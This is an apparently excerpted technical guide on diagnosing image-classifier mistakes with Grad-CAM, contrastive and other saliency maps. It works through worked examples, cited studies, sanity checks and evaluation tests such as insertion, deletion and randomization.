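Software can compute Grad-CAM at any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located the tiger cat progressively worse in earlier layers of VGG-16, which respond to simpler patterns that many classes share. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that, for a 224-pixel image, deep layers give maps of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, while shallow layers give 56 by 56 maps with more noise and less difference between classes. The cells in these maps are 32, 16 and 4 pixels wide, respectively. On a 7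 by 7 map, a computer mouse and the edge of the desk beneath it may share a cell. Interpolation draws a smooth outline around them, but the outline doesn't show which one mattered.

Some newer methods combine maps from several layers. *Combi-CAM* (2026), a study of networks that identify where a photograph was taken, lists several of these methods, including Layer-CAM, which keeps the highest value from any stage of the network. But the sharper detail comes from layers that separate classes poorly, so it is less reliable for explaining why one class scored higher than another.

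"The last layer" can also be ambiguous. *CASE* (2025) reports that the final convolution in DenseNet-201 has fewer than 20 active feature maps per class on average, compared with several hundred in VGG and ResNet networks. Maps from that layer still differed clearly between classes. When the researchers switched to a nearby normalisation layer, the results became less consistent. An investigator should therefore specify one layer by its exact name and use it for every map.

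### Logit or probability

A map of the probability answers a different question from the usual map of the logit, because the gradient of a softmax probability p involves every class:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big)$$

In the two-detector example, softmax gives "sandbar" 82% and "volcano" 18%. A Grad-CAM map of the "sandbar" probability has 0.34 in each lower cell and about −0.22 in each upper cell, which the ReLU sets to 0. The peak adds to the "sandbar" logit but lowers the "sandbar" probability, because it raises the "volcano" logit more. Cai proves that, in general, a probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's map and the other classes' maps.

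*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes a problem with using the logit. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies with the image. Suppose both classes in the example gain 3 on their peak weight. The scores become 11.5 and 13, the gap is still 1.5, and the network gives the same probabilities as before for every image. But the "sandbar" map now has 3.5 in each upper cell and 3 in each lower one, so it highlights the mountain. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a real image classifier. The alteration made every logit depend on one corner of the last layer. This badly distorted the logit-based Grad-CAM maps but did not change the probabilities or the probability-based maps.

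That network was built deliberately, but ordinary training does little to prevent a milder shift because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. The investigator can remove a shared term by subtracting one class's logit map from the other's.

Confident mistakes are hard to map using probabilities because the gradients can be close to zero. The factor p in front of the formula shrinks the gradient when a class's probability is near 0, and the bracket shrinks it when the probability is near 1. In a confident mistake, the first happens for the correct class and the second for the predicted class. When VGG-16 classified a boxer as an "airliner", the factor p for "boxer" was about 10⁻²⁰.

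Sources disagree on whether to compute the map from logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM, where gradients can vanish, and probabilities for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found roughly the reverse, with Grad-CAM and its relatives doing better on probabilities and integration-based methods doing better on logits. Lerma and Lucas rely mainly on mathematics, while the benchmark relies mainly on measurements, and neither studied misclassified images in particular. When applying Grad-CAM to a misclassified image, it is safer to start with logit maps of the predicted and true classes, because extreme probabilities don't make their gradients vanish. A probability map is a useful check when the network was less confident.

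### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps at its end. Its layers mix information between the image patches, often 14 by 14 of them, and attention weights set how much each patch takes from every other. Attention rollout combines these weights across all L layers:

$$R = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

Here A is a layer's attention matrix, and the identity matrix I stands for the part of its own information that each patch keeps. The formula doesn't include the class, so rollout gives the same map for "sandbar" and "volcano" and can't explain why the model chose one over the other. Sarpong and Commey also cite work showing that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same predictions.

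Relevance propagation is a better choice for diagnosing errors. It starts from one class's score and distributes it back through the attention and other layers, keeping the total constant at each step. The input gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP work on transformers without changes. Grad-CAM works if the software arranges the patches' internal values back into a grid. However, many vision transformers read the class from one extra token, so the patch values that leave the last layer have no effect on the score. Their gradient is zero and the map is empty, so the investigator has to take the values from before the last attention step.

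### What to report

With so many choices, two maps of the same error can disagree without either being faulty. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their taxonomy, published in July 2026, traces such differences to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the baseline
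- the path from the baseline to the image
- the way the method picks altered copies
- the quantity that a backward rule keeps constant

Integrated gradients can give different attributions for different baselines, and each is correct for its own baseline. For example, a score might be the product of two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the score. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because only that feature changes between the baseline and the input.

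Their checklist has ten items. Three define the question: the model and exact score, the unit that counts as a feature (with any processing for display), and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it removes features, its path or sampling plan, its mathematical guarantees, and its approximation error (with any random seeds). The last three cover the evidence: a check that the map depends on the trained model, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

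One sample report describes integrated gradients for a ResNet-50. The score is the logit of the predicted class, the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, and the integration uses 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. For a misclassified image, the report would also have to list the logit of the true class as a score. The entry describing how the maps are displayed matters more than usual here, because a reader can compare the brightness of the maps for the two classes only if both use the same scale.

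## Comparing the predicted class with the true class

The map for the predicted class shows where the evidence for a mistake was, but the evidence for the true class may be in the same place. Apache MXNet's tutorial *Visualizing Decisions of Convolutional Neural Networks* examines a photograph of a volcano that VGG-16 labelled "spider". The tutorial explains the error with maps for "spider" alone, and remarks that after seeing them it is hard not to see the spider. If a map for "volcano" had highlighted the same slopes, the slopes would not explain why "spider" scored higher.

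Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, drew both maps for a similar error. GoogleNet, a convolutional network, scored a photograph of a screwdriver 50% for "syringe" and 38% for "screwdriver", and the two Grad-CAM maps were almost identical. To test whether people could tell such pairs apart, the team showed 120 students two class names and two maps of a photograph, made by covering random parts of it, and asked which map belonged to which name. When the maps were drawn separately, students who had trained neural networks were right 45% of the time and beginners 40%, no better than guessing. When the maps were drawn to contrast the two classes, the experienced students were right 83% of the time and beginners 75%.

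Similar classes get similar maps because the classes share features. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala. If a network has a single output layer, Grad-CAM weights each feature map in proportion to the weight that connects it to the class in that layer. These weights are very similar for the two birds. The blue body raises both scores, so it dominates both maps, although the birds differ mainly in their wings.

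### Measuring the overlap

*CASE*, first released in June 2025, measures how common this is. The researchers sampled 1,000 validation photographs per network and kept the correctly classified ones. For each photograph, they drew one map for the network's top class and one for its runner-up, selected the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and calculated the share of pixels the two selections had in common. Two random selections would share about 5%. The researchers used a far more lenient standard, testing only whether the median overlap was below 50% with a one-sided Wilcoxon test. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. Values below 0.05 count as a pass, and values near 1 indicate that the overlap was typically above half.

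| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| Layer-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, and only at the last convolution. Some of the overlap probably comes from the maps being coarse. On a 7 by 7 map, 5% of the image is about two and a half cells, so two maps that peak in the same place will overlap heavily even if they differ everywhere else.

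The test left out misclassified photographs. Unlike the runner-up in a correct prediction, the true class in an error may be far down the ranking and draw on different features. An investigator can easily run the same calculation on a sample of errors, with the true class in place of the runner-up.

### Subtracting one map from the other

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of such methods, recommends asking why the network chose the predicted class over the closest alternative. In error diagnosis, the relevant alternative is the true class, even if other wrong classes scored higher.

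A contrastive map answers that question by showing the evidence for one class over another. Let a be the predicted class and b the true one. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the Grad-CAM weights subtract:

$$\alpha_k^a - \alpha_k^b = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial (y^a - y^b)}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Multiplying by the feature maps and adding up gives

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^a A^k - \sum_k \alpha_k^b A^k = \sum_k (\alpha_k^a - \alpha_k^b)A^k$$

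The left side is the difference between the two Grad-CAM maps before the ReLU. The right side is the Grad-CAM map of a single score, the difference in logits. This holds for any network, including VGG-16.

In the two-detector example, subtracting the "volcano" map from the "sandbar" map gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in each upper cell and 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 in each lower cell. The four cells add up to 1.5, the margin by which "sandbar" won (7 against 5.5). The pale strip added 4.5 points to this margin, and the peak reduced it by 3. For VGG-16, the cells would not add up to the margin, just as the separate maps would not add up to the class scores.

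The subtraction has to come before any processing for display, since rescaled maps make "volcano" look like the higher-scoring class. The ReLU also erases differences between negative values. If a cell is −1 in the "sandbar" map and −3 in the "volcano" map, it favours "sandbar" by 2 points, but the ReLU sets both values to 0. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy pictures, while taking the gradient of the difference gave clean ones.

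Subtraction also removes any shift that all the classes' maps share. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that a class's contrastive maps against all the others determine its probability. If C is the map of class a minus class s, then

$$p_a = \frac{1}{\sum_s \exp\big(-\sum_{i,j} C^{(a,s)}_{ij}\big)}$$

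For the two-detector network this is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%, the same probability that softmax gives. Setpal and Liu use HiResCAM and assume an output layer without added constants. Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM in the example because the gradient is the same in every cell of a given feature map.

### Softmax as a contrast with every class

A probability map, as Cai proved, is already a weighted contrast with the other classes. Taking the target class's own term out of the sum in the softmax gradient shows the weights:

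$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \neq c}\beta_s\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x}\Big), \qquad \beta_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}}$$

The bracket compares the target class with a weighted average of all the others. The weights β add up to one and are largest for the strongest rivals. Wang and Wang (2022) built the method in *Why Not Other Classes?* on this result. In the two-detector example, "volcano" is the only rival, so its weight is 1. The factor in front of the bracket is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15. Multiplying by it turns the contrastive values of 2.25 and −1.5 into the 0.34 and −0.22 of the probability map.

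With more than two classes, the predicted class's strongest rival may not be the true class. In the invented case with logits of 9 for "sandbar", 8 for "volcano" (the true class) and 5 for "seashore", the "sandbar" map gives "volcano" a weight of 95%. If the logits of "volcano" and "seashore" were swapped, "volcano" would get only 5%. The map would then mostly explain why the network scored "sandbar" higher than "seashore", not why it scored "sandbar" higher than "volcano".

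*DiffGradCAM* (2025) avoids the small factor in front by mapping a logit minus a baseline computed from the other logits. The baseline can be their mean, their maximum or the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The gradient of the logarithmic version is the bracket above, so it still compares the class with all the others and doesn't shrink when the network is confident. However, it also keeps the same weights. To explain one particular error, it is better to map the difference between the logits of the predicted and true classes.

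### Contrastive methods and their results

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, ask "Why P, rather than Q?" They compute the network's loss as if Q were the correct label, then use the gradient of that loss at the last convolutional layer in place of Grad-CAM's usual gradient. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the result is the contrastive map multiplied by the probability of P, so it stays strong when the network is confidently wrong.

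In one example, Prabhushankar and colleagues used the Grad-CAM study's photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, for which their network predicted "bull mastiff". The ordinary map highlighted the dog's face, while the map contrasting this prediction with "boxer" highlighted the snout. The contrast looked much the same for most of the other 999 classes, since a dog's face distinguishes a bull mastiff from both a golf ball and a minibus. A contrast is therefore informative only when the two classes are similar. Prabhushankar and colleagues give examples like these but no accuracy scores.

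Wang and Wang tested their method on five datasets of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They chose photographs for which VGG-16 gave its second-ranked class a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as positive for that class. They then computed the second class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, this share was 0.290 before blurring. It rose to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the contrastive version. On the other four datasets, the share reached between 0.54 and 0.67 with ordinary Grad-CAM and between 0.80 and 0.89 with the contrastive version.

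In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the CUB-200 experiment and got 0.461 and 0.759, starting from 0.288. They had to correct an equation and one setting in a separate experiment, and their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM mostly gave maps unrelated to the image, with or without the contrast, though gradient-weighted attention rollout worked better. They also note that a method based on the gradient of the probability should be expected to do well on a test that measures probability. The results show that the maps find regions that shift the balance between two classes, but are weak evidence that the method is better in other ways.

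Contrastive and ordinary Grad-CAM gave nearly the same result when one class dominated. For photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions left the top class with a probability of 0.981 under ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 under the contrastive version. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many low-probability classes cancel each other out. They still consider contrasts useful for studying confident mistakes, provided the predicted class is compared with the true class.

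Eriksson and colleagues also report that the bird in Wang and Wang's opening example is mislabelled, so the example may not show a classifier error at all. The bird is labelled "black-footed albatross", and the network gave 73% to "northern fulmar" and 22% to "albatross". Blurring the regions that the contrastive map marked as evidence against "albatross" raised that class to 84%, while doing the same with the ordinary map lowered it to below 5%. A contrastive map can explain a preference between two classes whether or not the preference was a mistake.

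CASE removes shared evidence by projection instead of subtraction. For a target class with gradient g and an average gradient h over easily confused classes, it keeps

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

which is the part of g at right angles to h. The software picks the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on held-out photographs. To explain an error, the investigator should use the true class instead, since it may not be one of the three. In the two-detector example, projecting "volcano" out of "sandbar" gives −0.44 in each upper cell and 2.65 in each lower one. These add up to 4.41, so a CASE map can show which regions are distinctive for a class but cannot divide up the margin.

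This projection is designed to produce low overlap, so passing the overlap test is weak evidence that the map is right. The researchers therefore also masked the 5% of pixels that were brightest in each map and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be chance. On VGG-19, Layer-CAM and Score-CAM caused significantly larger drops than CASE (0.154 and 0.147 against 0.132). Features that two classes share can affect a class's score more than the features that distinguish them.

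By default, Finer-CAM subtracts only 60% of each rival's map and averages over the three most similar classes. On a dataset of 525 bird species, Zhang, Gu and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much further the target class's probability fell than its closest rival's. The difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM, a modest gain, and 0.198 for Finer-CAM with the second-ranked class as the only rival. Partial subtraction keeps more of the object visible, but the cells of the resulting map no longer add up to the margin.

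### Swapping features until the answer changes

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, corrected misclassifications by changing the network's internal values. Their method starts with a misclassified photograph and 20 correctly classified ones. It dims the feature maps around one cell at a time and reruns the rest of the network to find the cell that contributes most to the prediction. It then replaces that cell's features with the best match from the other photographs, preferring features that are similar to the originals, important in their own photograph and helpful to the correct class. It repeats these steps until the prediction is correct, and counts the attempt as a failure if that takes more than 100 rounds.

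Comparing the feature maps before and after the swap gives one map of what supported the wrong class and another of what supports the right class. In one example, a network had labelled a cactus wren "Geococcyx", the genus of the roadrunners. The first map highlighted the bird's head and the second its foot. Zhang, Yin and Lee conclude that the head led to the mistake and that the foot was decisive in correcting it.

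They tested the method on CUB-200 (birds) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). The insertion test starts with a blurred photograph and restores its parts, beginning with those the map ranks most important. A higher score is better. With a ResNet-50, their method scored 43.0% on the birds and 42.2% on the dogs, against 36.4% and 35.1% for Grad-CAM. The deletion test blurs the photograph in the same order, and a lower score is better. On the birds, their method scored 10.3% in one table and 9.3% in another, against 18.6% for Grad-CAM. On the dogs, it scored 12.1%, but SCOUT, an older contrastive method, did better with 11.2%.

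A swap that corrects the prediction is more direct evidence than a gradient, because the prediction actually changes. But the patched feature maps may not correspond to any possible photograph, and a different set of 20 photographs could lead to different swaps. The method finds one change that is enough to correct the prediction, but it may not be the only one or the smallest.

### Four patterns

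For each error, the investigator needs the two raw maps, on a common scale, to see what supported each class, and the contrastive map to see what favored one class over the other. Most errors should resemble one of four patterns, but no pattern is enough to establish the cause.

The maps for the predicted and true classes may highlight the same region. In the screwdriver example, both raw maps covered the tool, while the contrastive maps linked the handle to "screwdriver" and the shaft to "syringe". The most likely cause is that the classifier confuses similar classes, but both names may also fit the object, or the map may be too coarse to separate neighbouring objects. The saliency method can also cause the overlap. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that plain relevance propagation gave the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant"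 in a photograph of both animals, and that a contrastive version separated them. If the contrastive map is faint everywhere, the classes may have been nearly tied, so the investigator should check the difference between their scores.

**Different objects.** *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a photograph of a sundae to which a vision transformer gave 47% for "ice cream" and 44% for "chocolate sauce". The maps for the two classes highlighted different parts of the scene. When this happens, both classes may be correct, and the prediction counts as an error only because the label names the other object. The network may also have misidentified the unlabelled object, perhaps because its real class is not in the vocabulary, as with the chinchilla classified as a "hamster". Covering the unlabelled object and rerunning the network shows whether it could have recognised the labelled one. If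 the true class still scores low, the unlabelled object was not the only cause of the error.

**One part against the whole.** The map for the wrong class highlights one part of the object, such as the cactus wren's head, while the map for the true class covers most of it. The part may resemble the wrong class, the example may be unusual, or something may hide the features that would have led to the right answer. This pattern has to appear in the raw maps, because contrastive maps subtract whatever similar classes share and so nearly always highlight parts. Even a clear result doesn't show whether the network responded to the part's shape, colour or texture.

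**Object against background.** Setpal and Liu trained a ResNet-50 on photographs that showed every waterbird by water and every landbird on land. Its accuracy was 98.7% on test photographs with the usual backgrounds and 41.7% when the backgrounds were switched. To measure the background's share of the evidence, they added up the absolute values in the contrastive map outside the object and divided by the total for the whole image. The background's share averaged 46%. If the peak in the two-detector example is the object, the background's share there is 4.5 out of 7.5, or 60%.

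A high share of saliency on the background suggests a spurious cue, but the background may instead contain something that really looks like the predicted class, as a pale foreground can look like a sandbar. Cells in the last layer also respond to an area much larger than themselves, so a cell beside the object may carry evidence from the object. Or the background may have been no stronger than usual, and the object too small or dim to outweigh it. The investigator can check for a weak object by comparing the raw values on it with those on objects in correctly classified photographs of the same class.

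## Testing whether the map reflects the model

These patterns are worth reading only if the maps depend on what the network learned. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines a bird or a beach, but without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. They warn that a viewer who expects an explanation can easily read one into the highlighted edges.

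### Randomizing the weights

The main test used by Adebayo and colleagues replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't show anything the network learned in training. They randomized Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, starting at the output and working down until every weight was random. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same throughout.

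Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline and so copies some of the photograph into the map. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation between absolute values stayed high. An investigator who compares only the pictures would miss the scrambled signs. Grad-CAM passed, but not clearly. Its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation on SSIM, a common measure of visual similarity, perhaps because any two smooth, coarse maps look alike.

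In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on a training set of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how the digits differ. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, but the Grad-CAM maps became more broken up.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the weight test on VGG-16, the network in the original study of errors. The maps from guided backpropagation and several other methods that alter the backward pass, including some forms of relevance propagation, hardly changed with the weights of the higher layers. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that the maps from such methods converge to a rank-1 matrix. Such a matrix turns any input into a multiple of one fixed pattern, so starting the backward pass from "boxer"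 instead of "tiger cat" changes the strength of the pattern but not its shape. This would explain why the guided backpropagation pictures of the dog and the cat were indistinguishable.

The 2018 study also shows how edges can get into a map without any training. Take a network with a single 3 by 3 detector w, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient of its output y at a pixel is

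$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+m,\,j+n}\,w_{mn}$$

where a is 1 wherever the detector's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Across a plain patch of sky, a has the same value everywhere and the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, so the gradient changes too and the edge shows up in the map. Random values of w have the same effect.

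Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map, which depends on the trained weights, by a guided backpropagation map, which hardly does. Grad-CAM determines where the bright region is, but the sharp lines inside it may come from the photograph. The stripes and pointed ears in the "tiger cat" map are therefore weak evidence that the network used those features, as is any syringe-like outline in the "syringe" map.

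### Limits of the randomization test

A useless method can pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to the formula for SSIM, which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. It multiplies a term for how close the patches' averages are by a term for how well their patterns agree. The second term is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

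where cov is the covariance of the two patches, var the variance of each, and c a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero on average and this term is close to zero. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result. The noisiness of plain gradient maps helps them in the same way. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified reacts to random weights, and suggests that random weights may simply make the gradients noisier.

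A good method can also do badly on a randomization test, because randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 and randomized the rest. Relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake unmarked. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the upper layers can't use it, so an accurate map should stay dark there whatever the upper weights are. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry values past each block of layers unchanged, and randomizing one layer often left the logits close to their old values. An accurate map should then change little.

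Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring patches of each photograph in order of their importance on the map. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although both do better than guided backpropagation in tests that randomize the model's weights. Guided backpropagation may therefore be fairly good at finding regions that matter to the output, even if it can't show which class they matter to.

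Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of photographs affects the outcome. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, which the map may highlight whether the network is trained or random. They made a harder task by joining pairs of small photographs, one from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a ResNet-18 to name only the item from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but both halves when its weights were random.

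This is consistent with the pictures of the boxer and the tiger cat. Yona and Greenfeld's network was not trained to identify baboons, so training may have weakened its response to them in every layer. VGG-16 has classes for both dogs and cats, so it needs detectors for both. Guided backpropagation is weakest when the network has learned both of the classes being compared, which is usually the case when an investigator compares the predicted class with the true one.

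To test the map of an error, the investigator can randomize the network several times and compare the raw, signed values of the maps for both classes and of the contrastive map before and after. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions of the test that randomize all the weights at once or start with the lowest layers, so neither leaves trained lower layers in place. Using photographs with several objects makes the test harder to pass by accident. A map is no use for explaining the error if it stays the same after randomization, and it may still be wrong even if it changes.

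### Misplaced regions

Grad-CAM depends on the trained weights and can still highlight a place that added nothing to the score. The cause is the step that averages the gradient over each feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with an activation of 2, and the gradient of the class score is 4 in the first and 0 in the second. Only the first cell affects the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 2 and gives both cells 2 × 2 = 4. HiResCAM, the variant by Draelos and Carin, multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

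$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives 8 and 0. Other numbers lead to worse mistakes:

| Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 and 4 | 6 and 2 | 0 and 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 and −4 | 0 and 0 | 8 and −8 |

In the second row, Grad-CAM is brightest at a location the network did not use. In the third row, one cell supports the class and the other opposes it equally strongly, but Grad-CAM shows neither.

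Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact if a single layer of weights connects the last feature maps to the scores. The score is then the sum of every activation times its weight, plus a constant. The gradient at each cell equals the weight, so the HiResCAM map consists of the terms in that sum. The proof covers the cells of the last feature maps, not individual pixels.

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each feature map before the output layer, so the two methods give identical maps for them. The check is useful for networks that give different locations different weights. VGG-16 does this, but its three later layers mean that neither method is guaranteed to reflect the model. If the two maps of a VGG-16 error differ, the averaging has changed the result, and covering the region where they differ can show which map to trust.

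To see how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that the proof applied but Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could differ. They used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of everyday object. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the room. For a separate chest-scan network, Grad-CAM placed the evidence for two lung abnormalities on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM placed it in the lungs.

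Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, with five workers judging each pair. For most classes, the workers rated the Grad-CAM maps as larger, smoother and more focused on the object than the HiResCAM maps. For sofas, they rated Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of their answers and HiResCAM in 13%. The less accurate map thus often looked better, and in a misclassified photograph it could hide the background that caused the mistake. Draelos and Carin conclude that maps shouldn't be judged by how well they overlap with the object. If a network recognizes trains by the tracks, a correct map has to highlight the tracks.

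### Removing and restoring regions

The insertion and deletion tests are more direct, because they change the photograph and rerun the network. With n regions of equal size, taken in the map's order of importance, each result is the average class score over all the steps:

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_c(\text{first } t \text{ regions only}), \qquad \text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_c(\text{all but the first } t)$$

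For an error, the natural target is the wrong class. In the two-detector example, the lower strip ranks first in the "sandbar" map. Deleting the strip leaves "sandbar" at 1 and "volcano" at 4, so the error disappears, as it did under occlusion. Deleting the peak leaves "sandbar" at 6 and "volcano" at 1.5, so the error remains. If hiding both halves brings the scores to zero, the deletion result is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for the map's order and (6 + 0)/2 = 3 for the reverse order. The insertion results are 6.5 for the map's order and 4 for the reverse. The map's order does better on both tests, since a lower deletion result and a higher insertion result are better.

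Most published tests track the probability instead of the logit. Since the probability also depends on the other classes, an investigator should record the logits of both classes at every step. It also helps to note how much of the photograph is covered when the prediction changes, and what the new prediction is. A switch from "sandbar" to "volcano" supports the explanation, while a switch to "envelope" suggests that the network is reacting to the cover.

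As with occlusion, the cover itself can change the scores, because it makes the photograph "outlier-like", as Binder and colleagues put it. A grey rectangle adds straight edges and a flat colour, and a boat-shaped hole still shows where the boat was. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy, which keeps the photograph closer to a natural one but may leave enough colour for the network to recognize the sand. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) cite a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that tests of this kind rank methods inconsistently. An investigator should therefore try at least two kinds of cover, and also apply them to regions of the same size elsewhere in the photograph.

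Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion similarly to check Grad-CAM. They measured the rank correlation between each map and the drop in score when they covered each patch, using 2,510 photographs. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than guided backpropagation, but all three correlations are weak, so a single Grad-CAM map is a poor substitute for covering a region and rerunning the network.

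### Searching for the regions that matter

Instead of testing the order that a map suggests, a program can search for the best order itself. A greedy search divides the photograph into regions and tries adding each one to the set chosen so far. It keeps the region that most improves

$$F(S) = p_c(S) + 1 - p_c(\text{all regions except } S)$$

where p is the probability of the target class. The first term is high if the chosen set S is enough to produce the answer, and the rest is high if the answer fails without it. The search then tries all the remaining regions again, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions.

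*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a faster version. At the start of each phase, it tries every remaining region once and accepts the best. It drops regions whose gain is far below the best one's, sets middling ones aside, and retests only a small group of strong candidates. When their gains become too small, it starts a new phase.

Gu and colleagues tested the search specifically on classifier errors, which few studies do. For each of three classifiers, they took 2,000 ImageNet photographs it had misclassified, divided each photograph into about 50 regions, and ran each method first for the predicted class and then for the true one. The table gives their results for a ResNet-101. RISE hides random parts of the photograph many times and averages the masks, weighted by the score. HSIC measures how strongly the score depends on whether each part is visible. Higher insertion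 scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Insertion, predicted class | Deletion, predicted class | Insertion, true class | Deletion, true class | Runs per photograph, predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.275 | 0.174 | 0.090 | 0.051 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.293 | 0.162 | 0.092 | 0.049 | – |
| RISE | 0.373 | 0.107 | 0.146 | 0.032 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.354 | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.037 | 1,536 |
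| Greedy search | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.436 | 0.018 | 1,738 |
| PhaseWin | 0.631 | 0.058 | 0.387 | 0.019 | 987 |

PhaseWin came close to the greedy search with a little over half the runs. The top methods ranked in the same order on the other two classifiers. With the predicted class as the target, PhaseWin's insertion result was 0.642 for a CLIP vision transformer (an image-text model) and 0.426 for a convolutional CLIP model, compared with 0.413 and 0.254 for RISE. PhaseWin fell noticeably short of the greedy search mainly on the roughly 13% of classification photographs with unstable region rankings, where a region's early gain poorly predicted its later contribution.

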